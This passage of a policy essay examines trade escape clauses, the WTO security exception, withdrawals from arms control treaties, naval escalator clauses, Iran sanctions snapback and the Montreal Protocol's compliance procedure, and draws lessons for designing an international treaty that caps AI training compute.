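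By then the United States had protected its steelmakers for more than twenty months, and it owed no compensation for that period. WTO remedies aim to make a government stop breaking the rules, not to repair past injury. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this approach to the GATT Secretariat of the 1950s and 1960s. If a government that loses a case fails to comply, the winner can ask for authorisation to retaliate, up to the value of the trade it is losing. Vidigal notes that complainants seldom retaliate even when they have permission.

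### Did governments pay to escape?

According to the theory in the previous section, governments will use an escape clause all the time unless using it carries a burden they agreed on in advance. Krzysztof Pelc's *Seeking Escape* (2009) compares this theory with the record of the escape clause under GATT and the WTO. Pelc found that compensation was widespread only in the 1950s. Governments kept using the clause in later decades, mostly without compensating anyone, and it did not collapse from overuse.

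Pelc argues that the trade system came to rely on what he calls an appeal to exception. A government has to persuade the other members that circumstances outside its control forced it to act, and the risk of failing to persuade them discourages abuse. In *The Evolving Design of Flexibility* (2016), Pelc compares this with the reasoning of medieval church lawyers, who held that a necessary act was never a violation. If the government has done nothing wrong, it is hard to see why it should owe compensation.

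This is awkward for the theory if the cost has to be compensation. But it doesn't show that escape carried little cost. Governments that expected to owe compensation may have chosen antidumping duties instead, and those cases would not appear in a record of escape clause use. Bown's figures of 18 and 700 suggest that many governments did this. Investigations also take time and money, which is the kind of cost Beshkar and Bond mean. Both mechanisms seem to have mattered in the steel case, where the Appellate Body rejected the American claim and Bush also had $2.2 billion of exports at stake.

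Under the 1994 agreement, governments no longer had to compensate their trading partners for the first three years of a safeguard measure. This did not lead to a rush of claims. In Beshkar and Bond's data, governments opened safeguard cases on only 0.39 per cent of product lines and adopted measures on 0.16 per cent. But this is only a partial test of waiving compensation, because governments could still use antidumping duties and the Appellate Body was much stricter than the reviewers of the hat case. By the end of 2003 it had ruled on safeguard measures in six disputes, and the government that imposed the measure had lost every time.

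Specifying a remedy can also make it too easy to break the rules. Brewster (2013) argues that a state that breaches an agreement but complies with the specified remedy may lose less of its reputation than one that just breaks its word, and that governments may design the system that way on purpose. This is probably fine for a shoe tariff, but not for a cap meant to prevent a dangerous training run.

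### Does flexibility lead to deeper commitments?

Supporters say escape clauses have benefits beyond keeping an agreement alive. In *The “Architectural Challenge” of International Rules* (2016), Pelc describes flexibility as a form of insurance that lets states make deeper commitments and brings more states into the agreement.

Kucik and Reinhardt tested this claim in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008) because there was little evidence for it. They focused on antidumping, the form of flexibility that governments use most. There were more than 2,900 antidumping investigations from 1995 to 2006, about nine times as many as for safeguards and anti-subsidy duties. WTO members can use antidumping measures only if they have a domestic antidumping law, so Kucik and Reinhardt compared countries with and without one. Countries with such a law were more likely to join the WTO, and they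 accepted lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice.

The main difficulty is that countries choose whether to pass an antidumping law. A government that plans to open its economy may pass one while joining the WTO, and the decision to liberalise would then explain both the law and the low tariffs. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model corrects for this choice. Antidumping is also an unusual escape clause, because a government that uses it accuses a foreign company of unfair pricing and doesn't have to claim an emergency.

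Evidence from individual products has a similar weakness. Beshkar and Bond cite another study by Pelc, which found smaller gaps between tariff ceilings and actual tariffs in sectors where countries had used antidumping duties or similar measures. Governments may have accepted tight ceilings because they could use these measures. But the same pattern would appear if tight ceilings led governments to use the measures, since a government with little room under its ceiling can't simply raise the tariff.

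On balance, the evidence suggests that flexibility helps governments make deeper commitments, although nobody has measured the effect cleanly. The case for flexibility is even weaker for AI, because a single training run allowed under an escape clause could defeat the purpose of joining.

### The security exception

GATT also has a much broader exception. Under Article XXI, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including trade in nuclear materials, the arms trade, and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article doesn't require an investigation, a time limit or compensation.

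Pinchis-Paulsen, in *The Making of the GATT Security Exception*, uses American archives to examine what the United States meant by this wording. The negotiators knew the wording was risky. In 1947, an American delegate told the others that the exception could not be so tight that it prohibited real security measures, or so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes.

Pelc (2016), in *The Twin GATT Exceptions*, asks why a clause that governments could use without penalty or review did not bring down the trade system. For decades governments used it sparingly, though some cases were odd. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions in 1977. When the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it agreed to a GATT panel only on condition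 that the panel not examine its security claim.

A panel first ruled on the meaning of the exception in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods that crossed Russia on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked Article XXI and said the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the exception was self-judging, meaning only the state invoking it can decide whether it applies.

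The panel rejected this view but left the state a lot of discretion. It held that a panel can decide, as a question of fact, whether there is a war or an emergency in international relations. Ordinary political or economic disagreements are not enough to count as such an emergency. A state may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. The state also judges whether its measure is necessary, and the panel checks only whether the measure could plausibly be related to those interests.

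The panel ruled for Russia. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014, and it accepted a very brief account of the security interests at stake. Saudi Arabia failed a similar test in 2020. That panel accepted that the rupture with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports coverage.

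### Steel tariffs under a different clause

In March 2018 President Trump imposed new tariffs of 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, this time on grounds of national security. Unlike Bush's tariffs, these had no expiry date and no schedule for reducing them, and the administration did not have to show that imports had surged unexpectedly.

The EU, China and several others said the US tariffs were really safeguard measures, and retaliated within months under the Agreement on Safeguards. In August 2023 a WTO panel ruled against China on this point, because the agreement covers only measures that a government takes under Article XIX of the GATT, and the United States had not invoked that article. On this reading, a government that calls its tariff a security measure deprives its trading partners of their right to retaliate under the safeguard rules.

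Countries facing the tariffs could still challenge the security claim. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled in four cases that the tariffs did not respond to an emergency in international relations. The United States said that it would not let the WTO decide questions about its security, and appealed. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States spent years blocking appointments to it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by Kho, McNamara and colleagues, describes how members that lose a case can now prevent a final ruling by appealing "into the void". China also made such an appeal after it lost a case in 2023.

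Kho and colleagues argue that neither the text of Article XXI nor its negotiating history supports the American position that each state judges its own security. The United States repeated that position in a December 2025 paper on WTO reform. Its trading partners have responded to its tariffs in different ways. South Korea accepted a quota on its steel exports in 2018. After Trump ended the remaining tariff exemptions in 2025, India again claimed a right to retaliate under the safeguard rules, and the United States again answered that its tariffs were not safeguards.

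Other members have set up an interim appeal arrangement to keep the courts working for disputes among themselves. Pelc finds that it deters trade restrictions between participants and that the effect is growing. But the United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not address the security claims that caused most of the trouble.

### Who would check an emergency in an AI agreement?

This problem would be worse in an AI agreement, because a compute cap is itself about security. Suppose the agreement had a narrow escape clause that applied only when a non-signatory, such as State C, was training a model above the cap, and also had an exception with the wording of Article XXI. State A could claim that almost any training run was necessary for its essential security. It would then have no reason to use the narrow clause, which would require it to prove that C was training such a model.

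The simplest solution would be to leave out the general exception, but governments may refuse to sign without one. Arms control treaties have usually let each state judge its own supreme interests, but a state that invokes them has to leave the treaty. If an AI treaty must have a security exception, it could divide the decision along the lines of the Russian transit case. Independent reviewers would decide whether the emergency exists, for example whether C has the chips and is using them for a large training run. A would decide how to respond, within limits on compute and time already set in the treaty.

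The reviewers would have to work much faster than the WTO. Ukraine waited about two and a half years for its ruling, and the final ruling on the steel tariffs came twenty months after the tariffs began. A could finish a training run in that time. Training above the cap would need approval before the run started, whereas with a safeguard measure the government acts first and its trading partners complain afterwards.

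A could also help create the emergency it cites. *Economic Necessity in International Law* discusses this kind of moral hazard in the case of Argentina, which pleaded economic distress when foreign investors brought claims against it. Customary law does not allow a state to plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. An AI treaty could have a similar rule, so that A could not sell C the chips for a training run and then cite that run as a reason to escape.

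Another proposal in the trade debate would end review of security claims and give affected countries an immediate right to rebalance. This would be quick, and Washington might accept it. But B would probably rebalance by training a larger model too, which would loosen the cap for everyone.

The first paragraph of Article XXI also lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Trade officials can usually manage without such information because tariffs are public. If negotiators copied this paragraph into an AI agreement, A could refuse questions about its data centres, and B might never learn that A had exceeded the cap.

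## What happened when states left arms control treaties?

Arms control treaties usually let each state decide for itself whether an emergency justifies leaving, so the main formal restraints on withdrawal are the requirements to give reasons and advance notice.

### The supreme-interests clause

The standard wording for withdrawal clauses dates from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Article IV lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

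*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) cites Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief lawyer when the test ban was negotiated. Chayes held that the withdrawing party alone decides whether events are extraordinary, concern the treaty's subject and endanger its own supreme interests. On paper, the requirement that events concern the treaty's subject excludes some excuses. For example, State A could not properly leave a compute cap because State B had raised tariffs on cars. But if A did so anyway, the clause would give B no tribunal to complain to.

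The 1963 treaty does not require a withdrawing state to give reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires the state to describe the extraordinary events in its notice, as did most of the later American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties discussed below. According to *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019), states can easily satisfy such requirements. A written statement at least gives the other parties something specific to dispute.

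A withdrawing state must notify the other parties and, under the NPT, also the UN Security Council. The notice period is three months under the test ban and the NPT, and was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The state must keep complying during that period. Helfer explains that it remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves, and that under the Vienna Convention it may revoke its notice before the notice takes effect.

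The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines doesn't require a withdrawing party to claim that anything extraordinary has happened, but the party must give "a full explanation" of its reasons to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. It can leave after six months or, if it is then engaged in an armed conflict, when the conflict ends. This prevents a state from leaving when it most wants to use the weapon.

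AI treaties have reused the older wording. *Article XV* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It repeats it almost exactly but requires twelve months' notice.

### How often states leave treaties

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. At least one party had left 191, or 3.5 per cent, of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Withdrawal was uncommon, but from 1975 a state left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days.

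Many of these departures were administrative. A foreign ministry might clear out obsolete agreements, or a state might leave an old labour convention automatically when it ratified the revised version. Helfer also found more withdrawals from older treaties. Parties had left 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949. This may mean that treaties become outdated, but parties have also had more time to leave the older ones.

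Of the arms control cases in the table below, only North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 falls within the scope of Helfer's count. Helfer excluded treaties with only two parties, treaties without an exit clause, and notices that states retracted before they took effect. Japan's 1934 notice came before the period he covered, and the INF Treaty ended after it.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how negotiators write exit clauses, not how governments use them. About 86 of the 142 agreements in their random sample had such a clause, and only these provide evidence on notice periods. Most of the sampled agreements are bilateral, so they are a weak guide to large multilateral treaties. The share with an exit clause also varies between samples. Helfer mentions an earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971, in which nearly 90 per cent had one.

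*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports that later work by Koremenos found treaties are more likely to have long notice periods if the parties have strong incentives to cheat. The nuclear treaties don't fit this pattern well. Their parties had plenty of reason to worry about cheating but chose notice periods of three or six months, while twelve months is common in other treaties. Perhaps governments that feared for their survival were unwilling to wait longer to leave.

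### The cases compared

The dates in the table follow the treaty texts and the governments' own notices and announcements.

| Case | Notice required | Notice given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | 29 December 1934 | The treaty ended for all parties on 31 December 1936 |
| North Korea, NPT | Three months | 12 March 1993 | North Korea halted its withdrawal on 11 June 1993 |
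| United States, ABM Treaty | Six months | 13 December 2001 | The treaty ended on 13 June 2002 |
| North Korea, NPT | Three months | 10 January 2003 | North Korea claimed to be free the next day |
| United States, INF Treaty | Six months | 2 February 2019 | The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 |
| Russia, New START | Three months to withdraw, with no provision for suspension | None (Russia announced a suspension on 21 February 2023) | The treaty expired in February 2026 |
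| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine convention | Six months | 27 June 2025 | They left on 27 December 2025 |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could have. By 1934 Japan wanted an equal limit, and when the other two refused, it gave notice that it was leaving, without accusing anyone of cheating. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone and required all of them to hold a conference within a year. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the following month.

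The United States, Britain and France then agreed on a new treaty without Japan. It included an escape clause, which is rare in arms control. The clause let a party exceed the limits on ship size if a state outside the treaty built larger ships. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above the limit of 35,000 tons, and the three powers raised the limit to 45,000. Japan was in fact building two of more than 60,000 tons. The clause addressed the same problem that State C's training run raises, and it worked in that the parties could respond without ending their treaty. But they had to guess how large a response they needed, and they set the new limit too low.

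The United States also left the ABM Treaty, a 1972 agreement restricting defences against long-range missiles, without accusing Russia, the other party, of a violation. In its notice, the Bush administration said that states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States needed to develop and deploy missile defences. Russia lost the treaty's limits on American missile defences even though the threat cited in the notice came from others.

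Vladimir Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, before the notice period ended, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty on reducing deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had not entered into force. Not all of the consequences were visible by the summer of 2002. In 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons that could evade missile defences and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal.

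North Korea's case began with a suspected violation. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, demanded access to two sites because of inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal the next month, citing American-South Korean military exercises and the agency's alleged bias. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider.

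After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It did not revoke the notice, and neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending one. In a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. After that deal broke down, it announced in January 2003 that it was ending the suspension, and argued that only one day of its notice period remained.

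On the stricter view, North Korea needed to give a new three months' notice. The parties to the NPT have never agreed whether its withdrawal was valid. In its 2003 statement, North Korea said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. It tested one in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Koremenos (2014) points out that the NPT has no formal punishment provisions even though its parties face severe enforcement problems, and argues that parties to such treaties implicitly understand that punishment is possible. This implicit threat did not keep North Korea in the treaty in 2003.

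The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States first made the accusation publicly in 2014 and gave notice of withdrawal in 2019, citing a Russian cruise missile as the extraordinary event that justified leaving. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. NATO's members supported the United States. President Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely.

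The United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice, in response to Russia's alleged breach, and Russia announced that it would do the same. The United States therefore considered itself free of the treaty's limits during the notice period. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched missile that would have violated the treaty. Russia proposed that neither side deploy such missiles and said it would refrain as long as the United States did. Russia ended this restraint in August 2025.

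In 2023, Russia "suspended" its participation in New START rather than withdrawing, and blamed American support for Ukraine. The 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits, but it no longer allowed inspections or exchanged the required data. The United States responded by withholding its own data. For the treaty's remaining three years, each side had to rely largely on its own intelligence to judge compliance.

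New START could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the United States and Russia did this in 2021. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but New START expired without a successor. The two governments had known the end date for five years but disagreed too much to negotiate a replacement in that time.

The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine convention were mainly a response to a state outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all cited the growing military threat from Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross criticised the decisions. The convention remained in force for its more than 150 other parties. Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. It announced a suspension instead, and several parties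 objected that the convention did not allow one.

A state can face consequences for leaving a treaty even when it has the right to leave. Using data on treaties registered with the United Nations, the political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. The cases above fit this finding less neatly. The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty five months after the United States gave notice that it would leave the missile defence treaty, perhaps because each still wanted something that only the other could provide.

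### What notice periods achieve

A notice period can give diplomats time to talk the leaving state out of its decision. This happened in 1993, when the approaching deadline helped bring American and North Korean negotiators together. Helfer describes another case in which the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, got the changes it wanted, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. Domestic opponents can also use the time. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but one of its own courts ruled the notice unconstitutional, and the government revoked it.

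In these examples, somebody could still change the outcome. The United States wanted new liability rules more than it wanted to leave, and North Korea seems to have wanted talks with Washington. Japan, by contrast, left despite a two-year notice period and a compulsory conference. A long notice period helps diplomacy only if there is some offer that the departing government would accept.

Notice also gives the other parties time to prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that a long wait makes treaties more attractive, because no member can suddenly leave and take advantage of the rest. Two years' notice mattered in the 1930s because a battleship took several years to build. After Japan gave notice, the American and British navies could design new ships before the limits lapsed and start building soon afterwards.

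The state that is leaving can also prepare, and it has usually started earlier. Japanese naval designers were already working on giant battleships when their government gave notice, and the first was under construction by November 1937. The United States began work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the end of the ABM Treaty. In such cases, a government that has already decided to leave can use the notice period to prepare for the treaty's end while still complying with the letter of the treaty.

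A compute cap would be especially vulnerable to a state that prepares before it leaves. If the cap limited only training runs, state A could give six months' notice, spend that time buying chips, building data centres and collecting data, and start training as soon as the notice period ended. State B would have the same six months, but it would also have to find out what A was planning and catch up with preparations that A might have begun a year earlier. The notice period would protect B better if the treaty also restricted these preparations, or if inspections continued until A's withdrawal took effect.

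A government can also try to avoid the notice period. North Korea claimed to have served almost all of its notice ten years earlier, and the United States suspended its INF obligations immediately. Russia suspended New START without any notice period. An AI treaty could at least state whether suspension is allowed and whether a halted notice period restarts from zero, since both questions have caused trouble.

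### Did easy exit cause the collapse?

To leave these treaties, a state only had to declare that its supreme interests were in danger and wait a few months, but this may not be why the treaties failed. Helfer explains that, in theory, if exit is easy, governments will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into an agreement that may not last. But if exit is too hard, some governments won't sign, and others may violate the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome.

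The alternative explanation is that a government leaves because its interests have changed, and the exit clause affects only how it leaves. The timing of the exits supports this view, since an unchanged clause can't explain why a state left in one year rather than another. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one, with the same exit clauses throughout. No party left the landmine convention in its first quarter-century, and then five decided to leave within a few months, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

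States also find ways around restrictions on leaving. Helfer notes that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and that the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. They all returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating. North Korea was already under suspicion of cheating before it tried to leave the NPT.

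The Moscow Treaty is perhaps the best evidence against blaming withdrawals on easy exit terms. A party could leave with three months' notice, without claiming any extraordinary event. Neither party left, and the treaty lasted until New START replaced it in 2011. But neither had much reason to leave, because the treaty required little. It had no inspection system of its own, and its limit on warheads applied only on the last day of 2012.

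*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that identifies more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals from 1919 to 2019, finds that they peak in times of global transition, such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. This also fits the idea that changed interests drive exit. The dissertation finds fewer withdrawals from security agreements than from economic, labour or environmental ones. States may value their security agreements more, or they may find them harder to leave, since more than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had no exit clause.

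The ABM Treaty is the best example for the argument that stricter exit terms can keep a state in a treaty. American and Russian officials spent part of 2001 discussing how to reconcile missile defence tests with the treaty. If the United States had needed Russia's consent to leave, or had faced a wait of several years, its interests would still have changed, but it might have accepted an amended treaty that allowed more testing. A lasting compromise is doubtful, however, because the Bush administration wanted a full missile defence.

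These cases are famous because the treaties ended or a party left, so they provide little evidence about governments that considered leaving and decided against it. No state has withdrawn from the Limited Test Ban Treaty in more than sixty years, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, although both treaties have supreme-interests clauses. A fair test of these clauses would include all the years in which states could have used them but did not.

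Even with a larger sample, the effect of exit terms would be hard to isolate, because negotiators choose them with the future in mind. If they give shaky agreements short notice periods, short notice will be correlated with early collapse even if it causes none of it. Governments' interests are also hard to observe separately from their actions. Saying after a withdrawal that a government's interests must have changed explains nothing unless there was independent evidence of the change beforehand, as there was in Japan's demands for equality in 1934. Finally, a government may have signed only because the treaty had an exit clause, in which case a treaty that was harder to leave might never have existed.

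## Which treaties settle in advance what follows a violation?

Arms control treaties usually give a party a way to leave, but few specify what the others may do if a party violates the treaty. Helfer treats lawful exit and termination in response to a breach as separate subjects. Without an agreed response, the injured parties have to rely on the Vienna Convention's rules on material breach. A few agreements specify a response in advance. The London naval treaties of the 1930s let the parties exceed a limit if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided for United Nations sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, provides for helping a violator before putting pressure on it.

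### Proportional release in the London naval treaties

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy stayed out of these limits, and Britain feared that their rivalry in the Mediterranean would leave its own navy too small. The three governments therefore added what became known as an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside them threatened its security. Negotiators could write a similar clause for violations by a party.

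Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let a party exceed its tonnage limit if it believed that new ships built by a country outside the treaty materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needed and why, but it did not need their approval. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

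Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. European states outside the limits had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936). The United States, which had the same limit as Britain, decided to keep an extra 40,000 tons too. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. But Japan did not have enough old destroyers, and the Horowhenua Chronicle's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS* (1936) reported that it intended to keep 15,598 tons of submarines as part of its share.

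Article 21 didn't allow a party to respond to another's extra destroyers by adding submarines. American officials suggested that Japan invoke the clause separately for submarines, and by December it was ready to do so. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American view that Japan was the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines, as long as it used Article 21. The procedure was orderly but hardly restrained anyone, and two Pacific rivals gained ships because of a British problem in Europe. The stakes were also low, because the tonnage limits applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired.

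The 1936 treaty between the United States, Britain and France limited individual battleships to 35,000 tons. Article 25, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how it planned to depart from the treaty. The parties then had three months to agree on the smallest possible departure. If they failed, then for the rest of the treaty's term, each could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required.

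The treaty also contained a simpler rule for guns. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. Nobody could argue about whether the deadline had passed, but it came too late for Britain. Navy General Board, a naval history website, explains that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, so it had to choose 14-inch guns. The United States had a different schedule and could switch to 16-inch guns.

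### Raising the battleship limit without proof

Battleship size was a harder problem because Japan kept its plans secret. In February 1938 the three powers asked Japan about them. According to a chronology on ibiblio, they warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat reports of oversized ships as authentic. The Japanese ambassador in London then asked privately what assurances would be enough. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the British answered that Japan would have to say it was not building such ships and had no present intention of doing so, give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the other powers before it changed its plans. Japan never gave these assurances.

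The three powers were not sure of their own case. France said it could not confirm that Japan was building battleships above the limit. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence". He preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances. But that article only let a party depart from its announced building programme, so it was a doubtful basis for building larger ships.

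Hull soon accepted Article 25 and suggested how to invoke it without proof. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal to provide information left no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain used similar reasoning in its formal notice, which Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH* summarises. By 1 April, Britain and the United States had invoked the clause. France said it would do so only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

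Britain and the United States then disagreed about the new tonnage limit. The Americans wanted no limit, while the British navy wanted to stay near 40,000 tons, partly because its home docks could not take much wider ships. On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. According to Hansard (1938), the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest limit the governments could agree on. He said Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being.

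The treaty survived the use of the clause, although British officials had feared a year earlier that this would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to correspondence published by the US State Department. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and Italy accepted the revised limit in December. The treaty lasted until Britain renounced it at the outbreak of war in September 1939. But the new limit was still far below the size of Japan's ships, which the British and Americans had estimated at 43,000 tons or more.

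### Automatic sanctions under the Iran deal

In the 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators designed a procedure called snapback, in which a veto would restore the old sanctions.

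Under the Iran nuclear deal, a participant with a complaint first had to take it to a joint commission of the deal's members. Foreign ministers or an advisory board could also consider it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says this stage lasted 35 days or more. A state that was still dissatisfied could then stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", according to the deal's text as quoted in RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*. It could also notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", but did not have to.

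After notification, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, and if it failed, all the earlier sanctions returned. The sanctions therefore returned automatically only after a government chose to complain, and that government could not ask for just some of them.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, after the Council rejected its proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran. It had left the deal in 2018, but it argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to trigger snapback. A memo published by Just Security (2020) recounts that nearly every other Council member disagreed, holding that a state outside the deal was no longer a participant. The UN did not restore the sanctions.

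By then Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found that it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent, and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size. Yet Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025. They probably hesitated because it was all or nothing, and using it would leave them without their main threat. But Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to start the 30-day process by mid-September or lose the mechanism.

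The deadline led to some diplomacy, and Iran reached a new agreement with the inspectors in September. But on 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions relief. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the next evening. They included bans on uranium enrichment and missile development, and Iran said it would suspend its agreement with the inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

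Iran, Russia and China called the result invalid. The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. Iran and Russia said the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had never completed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it. Russia also said the participants had never reached a consensus on starting it. Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* notes that any party could trigger the procedure alone, which favours the Europeans on that point. It is less clear whether a complaint from 2020 could still support a referral in 2025.

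The UN Secretariat notified member states that the old resolutions applied again, but Russia and China continued to reject them. Although unable to block snapback in the Council, both could still refuse to enforce it. An analyst quoted in The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) suggested that Iran might have less reason to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if it could deny that the sanctions had returned.

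### Help and pressure under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone. The parties adopted a non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it in 1998. The procedure can begin when one party reports another, when the treaty's secretariat raises a problem it finds in the data, or when a government admits that it will miss a target. A state accused by another party has about three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require it.

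A committee of ten parties then examines the case and looks for an amicable solution. It can gather information in the country concerned if that country's government invites it. A state involved in the case cannot take part in adopting the committee's recommendations. The annual meeting of all the parties makes the final decision and can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, such as trade privileges.

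In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then widely used in refrigerators and aerosols, by the deadline of 1 January 1996, and asked for more time. The committee treated the request as a report of future non-compliance. That December, the parties supported international funding for Russia but also restricted its exports of the chemicals, over its objection. Donors linked their money to Russia's progress, and it stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

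Russia was short of money and had few plants to close, so its case doesn't show that the procedure would change the behavior of a government determined to cheat. The procedure also works only if somebody notices the problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, but neither the committee nor national reports had revealed the problem before the scientists did.

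### Comparing the responses

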